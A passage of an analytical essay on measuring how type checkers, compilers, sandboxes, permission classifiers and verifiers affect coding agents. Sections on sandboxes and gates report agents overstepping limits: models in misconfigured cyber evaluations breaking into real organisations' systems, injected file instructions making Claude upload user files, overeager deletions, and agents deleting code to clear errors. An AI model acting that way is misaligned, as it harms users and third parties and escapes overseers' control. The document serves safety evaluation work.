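Endoh's benchmark also compares Python with and without mypy, a type checker. This comparison is cleaner because the language, its libraries and the model's training on it stay much the same. With mypy, the agent took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long, depending on the phase. With Steep, a type checker for Ruby, it took 2.0 to 3.2 times as long as with Ruby alone, perhaps because Steep is less common in models' training data.

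These figures include the time spent writing annotations from scratch, which lengthened the average Python program from 235 lines to 326. A checker should add less work in a project that already has annotations. It may also help more there, because the agent has to fit its changes into code it did not write.

*Talk: Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes experiments by Meta's Pyrefly team, which develops a type checker for Python. Agents attempted tasks on existing code with and without a type checker, and tests determined whether they had succeeded. One set of tasks came from Meta's own code and the other from SWE-bench Verified. The exact success rates come from bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap*.

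| | Meta's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Type annotations in the code | Many | Few |
| Checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3 |
| Change in success with the checker | From 79.6% to 83.9% | No meaningful change |

On Meta's tasks, the checker reduced the failure rate by about a fifth, from 20.4% to 16.1%. Agents also took 21% fewer steps and generally finished sooner. This is the most direct evidence that a type checker can help an agent complete real tasks, but how strong it is depends on the number of runs, which isn't in the talk's transcript. With 500 independent runs in each arm, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about −0.5 to 9 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 to 7 points for 500 paired runs that disagreed on 10% of tasks.

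On SWE-bench Verified, the error messages distracted the agents, which often repaired imports, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures in nearby code instead of solving the task. A harness could try to prevent this by showing only the errors that an edit introduced. OpenAI documented faulty tests in the benchmark, and these may also have hidden a small benefit from the messages.

Each experiment fairly compares runs with and without a type checker, but the two experiments differ in their checkers, models and tasks as well as in their annotations. Any of these could explain the difference in results, so we can't conclude that type checkers help only in well-typed code. The Pyrefly team lists repeating the test on well-typed open-source code among the open questions.

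A factorial experiment could settle the matter by running the same model on a well-typed Python codebase and on a copy with the annotations removed, both with and without the same type checker. Python largely ignores annotations when a program runs, so the two copies should behave alike unless a library reads the annotations. Comparing the copies without the checker would show whether annotations help an agent understand code, and comparing them with the checker would show whether error messages are more useful when the code is well typed.

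### When the agent sees the errors

The Pyrefly team found that the way the harness delivered errors mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. Models that were only told a checker was available usually didn't use it. When the checker ran only once, at the end of a task, the models never went back to fix anything. Checking after every edit worked best, especially when the results arrived in a separate message instead of with the edit confirmation.

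Claude tried to fix every type error it saw, so irrelevant errors easily distracted it. GPT Codex worked on the task and ignored errors unless the harness forced it to deal with them. A team that tests a checker with one model and deploys it with another could therefore get different results.

Even a message reporting no errors seemed to help, apparently by confirming that the model was on the right track. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the regular interruption rather than from what the checker finds. A placebo arm could test this by sending a neutral message, such as "edit saved", after every edit. If agents did as well in that arm as they did with the checker, the team could leave out the checker.

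The Pyrefly team tried several ways of delivering errors. When a team picks the best of several versions, that version's score is likely to be partly luck, so the team should test the winner again on new tasks.

### Finding the right code

The analysis behind a type checker can also support a language server, a program that looks up information about code, such as where else it uses a given function. In a small study, *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared language server lookups with plain text search. Agents had to list every call to each of five Python functions. All the calls they listed using the language server were real, compared with 76% of those they listed using text search, but with either tool they missed about a third of the real calls.

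The benefit of the language server depended on how distinctive the names in the code were. In one TypeScript project with distinctive names, it made no difference. In another, which used names such as "html" and "stream" that also appeared in comments and unrelated code, it raised a combined accuracy score from 0.45 to 0.70. An experimenter who used only one of these projects could have concluded that TypeScript's types were useless to agents or very helpful, depending on which project they chose.

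Language servers are incomplete too. When agents renamed a function across several files, they made no mistakes with text search, but missed calls in three-quarters of the tasks with a basic language server. A better server made up most of the difference, but not all of it, because the renames also had to cover comments and strings, which the server did not search.

When agents could choose whether to use the language server, they used it in about half of their searches for calls, but in at most 6% when they only had to find the file to change. A study that recorded only whether the server was available would miss this difference.

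### Giving a model a compiler

A compiler translates source code into a program the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, including its type rules. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 programming tasks in C. In one arm, each model had a single attempt. In the other, a harness compiled the program and returned any errors, and the model had up to five attempts in all.

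The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The strongest model, Llama 3.3, went from 92.0% to 99.9%, and a small Qwen 3 model went from 18.0% to 97.4%. Kjellberg and colleagues also measured how similar every program was to a reference solution. Similarity hardly changed for most models, but it is a poor guide to whether a program works. They judged correctness by hand for only three tasks, with one program per model in each arm.

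| Verdict on 48 programs | Without the compiler | With the compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 10 | 18 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 14 |

Fewer programs were incorrect, but most of the improvement was in programs that were only partly correct. The net gain of four correct programs out of 48 could easily be due to chance.

The compiler arm also gives the model five attempts instead of one, which would improve its results even if it never saw an error message. For the small Qwen model, plain retries probably don't explain the whole gain, because about 15% of its first attempts in the compiler arm compiled. At that rate, five independent attempts would compile at least once in only 56% of tasks.

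However, the formatting instructions also changed. The first request asked for code without a description, while later ones asked for code in a marked block, which the harness could easily extract. The small Qwen model changed an average of 338 lines between its first and second attempts, compared with fewer than 30 for most of the others. Some of its 79-point gain may therefore come from clearer formatting instructions. An arm with five attempts and the same formatting request, but no compiler errors in the prompts, would show how much the errors contributed.

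Removing a compile error often leaves a program that still fails its tests. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), models received an error message and tried again. For six of the ten types of compile error, the new program passed all its tests in 12% to 15% of cases. For incompatible parameter types, which type checkers are meant to catch, the figure was 7.8%. Agents can also clear errors by deleting the code that caused them, as they often did with the architecture checker in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026). Test results are therefore a better outcome to measure than compile rates.

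### Blocking type errors as the model writes

Type-constrained generation checks code as early as possible, before each token is accepted. When the model proposes a token, a checker tests whether the code so far, including that token, could still become a well-typed program. If not, the checker discards the token and the model proposes another. Ordinary type checkers can't do this because they need a complete program.

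*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for part of TypeScript. In one example, a model is about to pass a number, `num`, to a function that accepts only text. The system blocks a comma after `num`, because that would end the argument while it is still a number, but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

In tests of six open models on short programming problems, the constraint cut compile errors by more than half. It also increased the share of programs that passed all tests. The relative increase averaged 3.5% when models wrote programs from scratch and was 37% when they repaired programs that did not compile.

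But the experiment could hardly have detected any harm from the constraint. Because the system did not support all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues used the constraint only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. A program that doesn't compile is already a failure, so regenerating it can't make the result worse. Regenerating also gives the model another attempt, and the experiment did not test a second attempt without the constraint. The results show what the constraint might do as a fallback, but not what happens when it applies to every program.

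*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested it on every program, using the same six models and ten runs per problem. The table shows the results on 159 problems with the least random sampling setting.

| Model | Passed tests, unconstrained | Passed tests, constrained | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
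| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Every model solved fewer problems with the constraint, and four of the six produced fewer programs that compiled. The main reason is that the system rejects many valid programs. In one example, a model was going to call a function named `isPalindrome` and define it further down, which TypeScript allows but the constraint does not. After writing `is`, the model had to choose a function that already existed, so it wrote `isNaN`, which tests for something else, and the resulting code was well typed but wrong. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

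To measure how common the problem was, Biagiola and colleagues checked 4,231 compiling programs that one model had written without the constraint. The constraint would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Mündler and colleagues' results excluded this benign loss because they never applied the constraint to programs that compiled.

Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a simpler language that programmers use for configuration files. For TOML, they could build a constraint that accepted everything the grammar allows. With it, the smallest model produced exactly the right file in 48.1% of cases instead of 31.3%, while a much larger and newer model stayed at 62.5%. When the researchers changed the constraint to forbid a space before the equals sign, the larger model's success rate fell to 1.9%. Forbidding comments had no such effect. A rule that looks trivial to a programmer can therefore greatly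 reduce accuracy if it blocks something the model habitually writes.

### Two arguments for typed languages

Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of the compile errors in their experiments were type errors, but most of the failed programs compiled. On one of the two problem sets, the models wrote 3,816 programs from scratch without the constraint. About 1,620 failed, and only 259 of those (16%) had type errors. For Gemma 2 27B, the share was about 7%. GitHub cites the 94% figure in *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* and invites readers to imagine 94% of their failures disappearing, but the figure covers only compile errors.

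Even if a checker led the model to a correct program in all 259 cases, 84% of the failures would remain. GitHub also points out that TypeScript became the most used language on its site in August 2025. Developers are choosing it partly because popular frameworks now set up new projects in TypeScript, and its popularity isn't evidence that their programs fail less often. The more modest claim that types catch some mistakes in generated code is reasonable, and Pyrefly's results on Meta's code support it.

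*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares bug-fix commits in two successive 28-day periods of work on a company's software by one developer, the paper's first author. Fixes rose from 46% of commits in the first period to 75% in the second, after the developer had switched from Claude Code to a different agent with a different family of models. These results can also be mistaken for evidence for static typing, but strict type checking was on in both periods, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a checker.

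The study also compares the two main languages in the project.

| Commits that were fixes | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (42%) | 50 of 79 (63%) |
| Python | 46 of 95 (48%) | 198 of 228 (87%) |

Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's checks caught errors early, but they call the differences within each period statistically insignificant. That is true of the first period, but a standard test on the second gives a p-value below 0.0001, so chance is a poor explanation for that difference. Types may not explain it either, because the Python code also had to pass mypy, and the project used the two languages for different jobs, TypeScript for its user interface and Python for its servers.

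Type-related fixes also seem too few to explain the gap between Python and TypeScript. If Python had matched TypeScript's rate in the second period, it would have had about 54 fewer fixes, but only 20 fixes in either language concerned syntax or types. Types could account for the gap only if many of their effects were recorded under other categories, such as logic errors.

The study identified fixes by keyword, as Ray and colleagues did, and counted repairs of compile errors and failed checks as fixes. Adding a type checker could therefore itself increase the number of fixes.

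### Counting the bugs that types can catch

The clearest evidence about types in human-written code comes from studies of the specific bugs a checker can prevent. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most code that could misuse memory, while C and C++ compilers accept it. In *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Google reported that the annual number of memory-safety flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, as developers wrote more of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. The total number of reported security flaws stayed at around 20 a month, so the total alone would not have shown this drop.

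The decline alone doesn't prove that the languages caused it, since Android's developers made other security improvements in those years. But Google had found no memory-safety flaws in Android's 1.5 million lines of Rust, whereas some of its C and C++ components had historically contained more than one per thousand lines. People had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Rust's compiler is a much better explanation because it blocks these errors.

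In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr collected 400 bugs that developers had already fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from before the fix, added type annotations, and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each checker detected about 15% of the bugs.

Because the researchers compared each piece of code with itself, differences between teams, projects and languages could not affect the result. They also knew every bug was real, because someone had fixed it. However, the researchers knew about the bugs when they wrote the annotations, and a developer who did not might have written less revealing ones. On the other hand, all 400 bugs had already got past the developers' own testing, so the sample leaves out errors that a checker would have caught earlier.

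A team could do the same with its agents' failures by collecting patches that failed in use, restoring the code as the agent left it, adding any missing annotations and running the checker. To reduce bias, whoever writes the annotations should not know what went wrong. The team should also run the checker on patches that worked, because a checker that flags those just as often is not detecting failures.

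The share of failures flagged would be an upper limit on the share the checker could prevent on those patches, because the agent also has to repair what the checker finds. For example, if the checker flags 15% of failures and the agent correctly repairs half of those, total failures fall by 7.5%, from 20% of tasks to 18.5%. Detecting that change directly would take about 11,000 runs per arm, by the formula for independent runs. Examining a few hundred failed patches first would be far cheaper, and if the checker flagged almost none of them, the team could skip the experiment.

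## Testing sandboxes and permission gates

Teams use sandboxes and permission gates to prevent harmful actions that a type checker can't stop, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder or sending a password to a stranger. Both produce easily published numbers, such as commands blocked or prompts avoided, but few of these show whether less harm occurred.

### What isolation can and cannot prevent

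A sandbox can restrict which folders an agent's programs can read or change (file isolation), which outside servers they can reach (network isolation), and which programs can run or which operating-system features they can use (command isolation).

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes a typical design. By default, commands can write only inside the folder where the agent is working, but they can read almost everything on the computer. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program a command starts. A program outside the sandbox receives network requests and forwards only those to approved domains.

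File and network isolation depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network isolation, an agent could read a secret key and send it outside the sandbox, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Even together, sandboxes and permission gates don't protect the area where an agent is allowed to work. An agent confined to a project folder can still delete the project. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a setting that lets it write files but not delete them, though it could still replace good text with bad.

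Approved domains have the same weakness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case, reported by outsiders, in which instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The product can't work without that service, so it was on the approved list, and the sandbox allowed the upload as its rules specified. Anthropic then changed the filter to also check which session a request belongs to.

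### Three different tests

A team needs to test whether an agent can get past the boundary, whether the boundary is configured as intended, and whether harm decreases in actual use. Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence of passing the other two.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) tested only the sandbox boundary. Yan's prototype allows harmless commands and blocks those on a list of destructive ones. It copies the workspace before running a command it can't classify, and restores the copy if the command fails. In the test, it blocked all 20 attempts to run listed commands.

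This shows that the filter recognises the commands on its own list. A destructive command that isn't on the list would presumably go through the copying step, but the prototype restores the copy only after an error, so a command that deleted the wrong folder without an error would take effect. The experiment also included no runs without the filter and used a model with only about 26 million parameters, so it can't show how much harm the filter would prevent with a capable agent. The delay is also larger than the 14.5% Yan reports. An installation took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, which is 39% longer.

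A harder boundary test looks for gaps that the designers didn't list. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined five products with their default settings. They chose 14 operating-system features that past attacks had exploited and checked how many of them code inside each sandbox could reach. Depending on the product, it could reach between 5 and 12. They did not attempt escapes, so the counts don't show whether code could escape through those features. They also declined to rank one product on its record of security flaws because, although its isolation software had no published flaws, nobody seemed to have looked for them systematically.

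They also found that some products adopted fixes to their isolation software immediately, while at least one was more than 471 days behind. A boundary that holds in the developer's latest version may not hold in the version a team installs.

Enabling Claude Code's sandbox in the settings also doesn't guarantee that every action runs inside it. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. The agent can also ask the user to let a blocked command run outside the sandbox, and its built-in file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. A trial request of the kind that would have caught Dhuri's mistake can show whether the sandbox is on. It should include a harmless write outside the permitted folder and a harmless connection to an unapproved domain.

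The third test is a paired experiment. Its unsandboxed arm can run on a disposable machine with copies of everything the agent might damage, so researchers can record real deletions and leaks without hurting anyone.

### When a sandbox is assigned but not in place

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in some of these exercises, a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated models connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the environments knew about it. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment adds a fourth incident, from January, which brings the total to seven runs. The company believes none of this would have happened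 if the isolation had worked as intended.

That belief is reasonable, since a model with no route to the internet can't break into a company there. But it describes the effect of the sandbox as correctly deployed, which compares a working sandbox with none. The effect as assigned compares every run that was supposed to have a sandbox with every run that wasn't, including runs where the sandbox failed. If a share c of sandboxes work, and the others make no difference,

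effect as assigned = c × effect as deployed

Suppose 4% of runs without a sandbox reach an outside system, a correctly configured sandbox always prevents this, and 10% of sandboxes are misconfigured. The sandbox arm then has a failure rate of 0.4%. The effect as assigned is −3.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.9, the share configured correctly, gives the effect as deployed, −4 points. A team deciding whether to adopt the sandbox needs the first figure, because it will misconfigure some sandboxes too. The second is the reduction it could get if it configured every sandbox correctly.

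The division works only if a broken sandbox is no worse than no sandbox, and Anthropic's incidents cast doubt on that. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and the models often mistook real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do and was relying on isolation. If such changes raised the failure rate behind a broken sandbox to 10%, the sandbox arm would fail 1% of the time. The effect as assigned would be −3 points, and dividing it by 0.9 would give −3.3 instead of the true −4.

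Dropping the misconfigured runs could bias the comparison. Configuration mistakes may be more common in complicated environments, where agents also have more ways to get out. The remaining sandboxed runs would then be easier than the runs in the other arm. It is better to report all the assigned runs, state how many had a working sandbox, and separately estimate the effect of the sandbox as deployed, along with the assumptions behind that estimate.

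The effect also depends on the model. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The same working sandbox would therefore prevent fewer incidents with the newer models. Anthropic also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. That run would belong in the arm without network isolation, because the model's access was intended and did not result from a sandbox failure.

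Anthropic later checked its permission gate against the three incidents it studied in depth and found that the gate would have blocked two. This kind of replay shows which actions the gate would have stopped, but not what the model would have done after being blocked.

### What an 84% drop in prompts measures

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic reports in its containment article that adding a sandbox cut these prompts by 84%, because commands run inside it no longer needed approval. This figure measures how often users were interrupted, so it doesn't show whether the sandbox reduced failures.

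The figure is consistent with either more harm or less. Anthropic says users approved about 93% of prompts, so they refused about 7 in every 100. If refusals were equally common among all kinds of prompt, the sandbox removed about six of those seven refusals. Users are safer if the sandbox contains the six actions they would have refused, or if they read the 16 remaining prompts more carefully. They are less safe if some of the six actions damage files inside the permitted folder. To find out, a team would have to record what happens to the files.

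### People and a classifier judging the same commands

Claude Code's newer gate, auto mode, replaces most approvals with a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. The first covers tools that only read files and actions allowed by narrow rules the user has set. The second covers edits to files inside the project. Actions in these two tiers run immediately. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

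In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with the older, manual gate. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it. The classifier then judged the same commands. The published totals break down as follows.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
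|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The difference is too large to be due to chance. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands.

The test setting limits what the gap means. The testers had no code of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Developers do look closely at some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of ordinary permission prompts. The study shows that people can miss an obvious danger among routine prompts, but 13.6% may not be the rate for engineers protecting their own database.

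Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but testers who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. Randomly choosing how many prompts come before the planted command would separate the two explanations.

The dangerous commands were also unlike many that agents attempt in practice. For example, an overeager agent asked to tidy up may delete a branch, which looks much like legitimate work. In Anthropic's other tests of the classifier, the miss rate depended heavily on the examples used.

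| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions by Claude | 52 | 17% |
| Planted commands in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work but also the least precise. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11%. The figure also comes from an earlier test, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. The 52 actions may not be typical, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, which leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

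Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for users who skip all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. The tester study adds evidence that many people with a manual gate don't review carefully.

### Blocks, attacks and pull requests

A gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 planted commands, so a test should also measure how often the gate blocks harmless actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees. If each action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

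At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the gate is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but false alarms alone could produce that figure, so it doesn't show how many blocks were justified. A false block does usually lead to only one retry, since the agent looks for another route.

In a separate test, Trajectory Labs, an outside company, planted malicious instructions where an agent would read them, trying 72 attacks ten times each. With auto mode, no attempt succeeded against any of three Claude models. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because so few attempts succeeded without auto mode, the test can't show how well auto mode works against this kind of attack.

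The same tests are more informative about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its own automatic gate, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic compares the 5.83% with its own success rate of zero, but the two systems differ in both model and gate.

Anthropic also reports that at business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests than non-users. Anthropic suggests that removing interruptions lets agents get more done. That is plausible, but the people who choose auto mode may already have been the heaviest users. Suppose the mode has no effect, heavy users ship ten pull requests a week, and light users ship six. If 75% of auto mode users and 30% of non-users are heavy users, auto mode users average 9 pull requests a week and non-users average 7.2, a difference of 25%.

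Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans in August 2026. Switching a random selection of accounts first would have shown how much the new default changed output. The number of pull requests would still be an incomplete measure, because some would be faulty or never merged.

### Harm, completion and refusal

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 716 tasks that test what agents do to a project rather than what they say about it. Each task has a legitimate goal and a hazard. The hazard may be a malicious instruction hidden in a file, a tempting shortcut such as resetting a whole database, or a warning in the project that makes the user's request unsafe. The benchmark records the agent's commands and changes to the project, and scores them after the run.

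In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared permission gates on 682 of these tasks. They had built a gate called Caper, which runs each command in a copy of the project with the network switched off. Caper then gives a language model a short report of what changed, which files the command read and what it tried to contact. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

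The study scored harm, safe completion and safe refusal separately. A safe refusal means the agent declined or stopped to ask the user before any harm occurred. The table adds the share of tasks that ended in none of these ways, for example because the agent simply failed.

| Gate | Harm | Safe completion | Safe refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 13.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% | 10.5% |
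| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% | 25.5% |

YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent undo it, so it isn't really a gate. Undoing a change doesn't help once a password has been sent off the machine.

The best system depends on the measure. Caper has the least harm, but a system that refused every task would have none. Agents with no gate have the most safe completions. YoloFS has the highest combined rate of safe completions and safe refusals, at 68.3%, but also the most harm in the table. Caper in Claude Code has the most safe refusals. Some SABER requests are dangerous to carry out as written, so refusing is not always a loss, but it is when the agent could have done the work safely.

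The combined score also obscures Caper's trade-off between preventing harm and completing tasks. With Caper, 67.8% of outcomes were safe, about the same as the 66.6% without a gate, and Wu and colleagues describe the total as unchanged. But harm fell by 13.0 percentage points and safe completions by 8.8, while safe refusals rose by 10.0 and other endings by 11.7. A team would accept that exchange if it considered preventing a harmful outcome worth more than about two-thirds as much as completing a task. The calculation is less favourable for everyday work, where hazards are rarer.

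To measure false blocks directly, Wu and colleagues made 102 pairs of tasks, with the same request and command in both tasks of a pair. The tool that the command ran secretly deleted or overwrote a file in one task and was harmless in the other. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. The same language model without the report of effects blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. Pairs like these are a good way to test any gate, because a gate that merely becomes stricter will block more of both the dangerous and the safe tasks.

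The study's fairest comparison of two gates is between auto mode and Caper in Claude Code, because both used the same harness, agent and decision-making model. Harm fell from 14.8% with auto mode to 10.0% with Caper. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 1.0 to 8.6 percentage points if the two arms are treated as independent, and a paired analysis of the tasks would probably give a narrower one. More than half of the reduction came from fewer information leaks. The comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because Wu and colleagues replaced its usual classifier model with one from OpenAI.

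The exact figures are also less certain because each system attempted each task only once, and because Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring rules after finding false alarms in their own runs. Caper still had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0%, compared with 16.0% for auto mode.

Missing results are a bigger concern. The rates cover only the tasks that received a verdict for every system in the main comparison, 580 tasks judging by the published percentages. Only 47 of the 84 tasks about destroying files remain. Hu and colleagues note that runs usually break down when an agent's destructive actions leave the project unusable, so the missing tasks may include some of the worst damage.

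### Taking more risks behind a guardrail

People may respond to protection by giving an agent longer jobs, more access or less supervision. Economists call this risk compensation. It can increase total harm even if each action becomes safer, because

total harm = number of actions × harm per action

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, and two of them cause harm. A gate halves the rate to one in 1,000, but the team now trusts the agent with 3,000 actions a week, so harmful incidents rise from two a week to three. The team may still be better off because it gets more work done, but it can't say that the gate reduced the number of incidents.

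The more dangerous actions a gate blocks, the more actions an agent can take before total harm exceeds the level with no gate. If the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions, the agent could take nearly six times as many actions before reaching that level. This assumes that the new actions are no riskier than the old ones, which is doubtful if the team also gives the agent access to its live database.

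Anthropic's own practice shows that this concern is realistic. Its containment article says a tight boundary "means you can relax oversight". Staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. The article says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

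Data from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy point the same way but don't establish a cause. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, and the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models and more ambitious users could explain all of these changes, even if guardrails had no effect.

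Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to have stopped checking each step and now watch for trouble instead. Interrupting can save a long job that is going wrong, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

A guardrail may also replace something riskier. In 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Users who switch from that mode to auto mode gain protection, while those who used to read every prompt carefully may lose some. Auto mode's effect on total harm therefore depends on which users switch to it.

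To test for risk compensation, a company could randomly assign teams to work with or without a sandbox for several months and let them decide how to use the agent. The company would record how many actions the agent took, how long it ran unattended, what access it had and how risky its tasks were. It would then compare harm per action, harm per completed task and total harm per team.

If harm per action fell but total harm did not, extra autonomy might be the reason. To check, the company could add two arms, one with the sandbox and one without, in which the teams keep their original limits on access and unattended work. Comparing these arms would show the sandbox's effect with autonomy held fixed.

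A company that doesn't want to leave anyone unprotected could give every team the same sandbox but tell only half of them about it. Both groups would have the same protection, so any difference in the jobs and access they gave their agents would come from knowing about the sandbox.

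## Testing verifiers and action checks

A verifier, such as a test suite or a second language model, checks an agent's work or its next step, whereas a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. The verifier's effect depends on how often it and the agent make mistakes, and on what the harness does after a rejection.

The simplest harness gives the agent one attempt and discards the output if the verifier rejects it. This can't increase the number of correct results, and it reduces that number whenever the verifier rejects a correct output. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), filtering single attempts at SWE-bench Verified through a language-model judge cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Other harnesses return the verifier's findings to the agent so it can try again, or collect several candidates and submit one that the verifier accepts. Checks on tool calls usually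 block a rejected call before it runs, return the reason, and let the agent propose another.

### How many accepted outputs are correct

Let p be the agent's success rate, s the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Among all outputs, a share ps are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so

share of accepted outputs that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

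The table applies this to a verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2.

| Per 100 outputs | Agent succeeds 60% of the time | Agent succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 57 | 19 |
| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 88% | 54% |

A team that tests a verifier on easy tasks will trust it too much on hard ones. For the weaker agent, halving the share of incorrect outputs that the verifier accepts (f) to 0.1 would raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 54% to 70%. Accepting every correct output would raise it only to 56%.

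Changing the model can also change f. The HumanEval programming problems have an original set of tests and a more thorough one. Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This may be because weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which verifiers catch easily (*Variation in Verification*, 2025).

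*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to report the opposite, that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The formula shows how both results can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the strong model writes a correct program 90% of the time and the weak model 10%. With Iyengar's values of f, 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. A team should measure f on its own agent's mistakes, and again whenever it changes the model.

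Language models that act as verifiers can have a high false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers they accept. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. If that verifier checked an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, only 38% of the answers it accepted would be correct. Some judges are also easy to fool. Single symbols or stock opening phrases raised Llama-3-70B's average false positive rate to 80.6%.

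### Retries and additional verifiers

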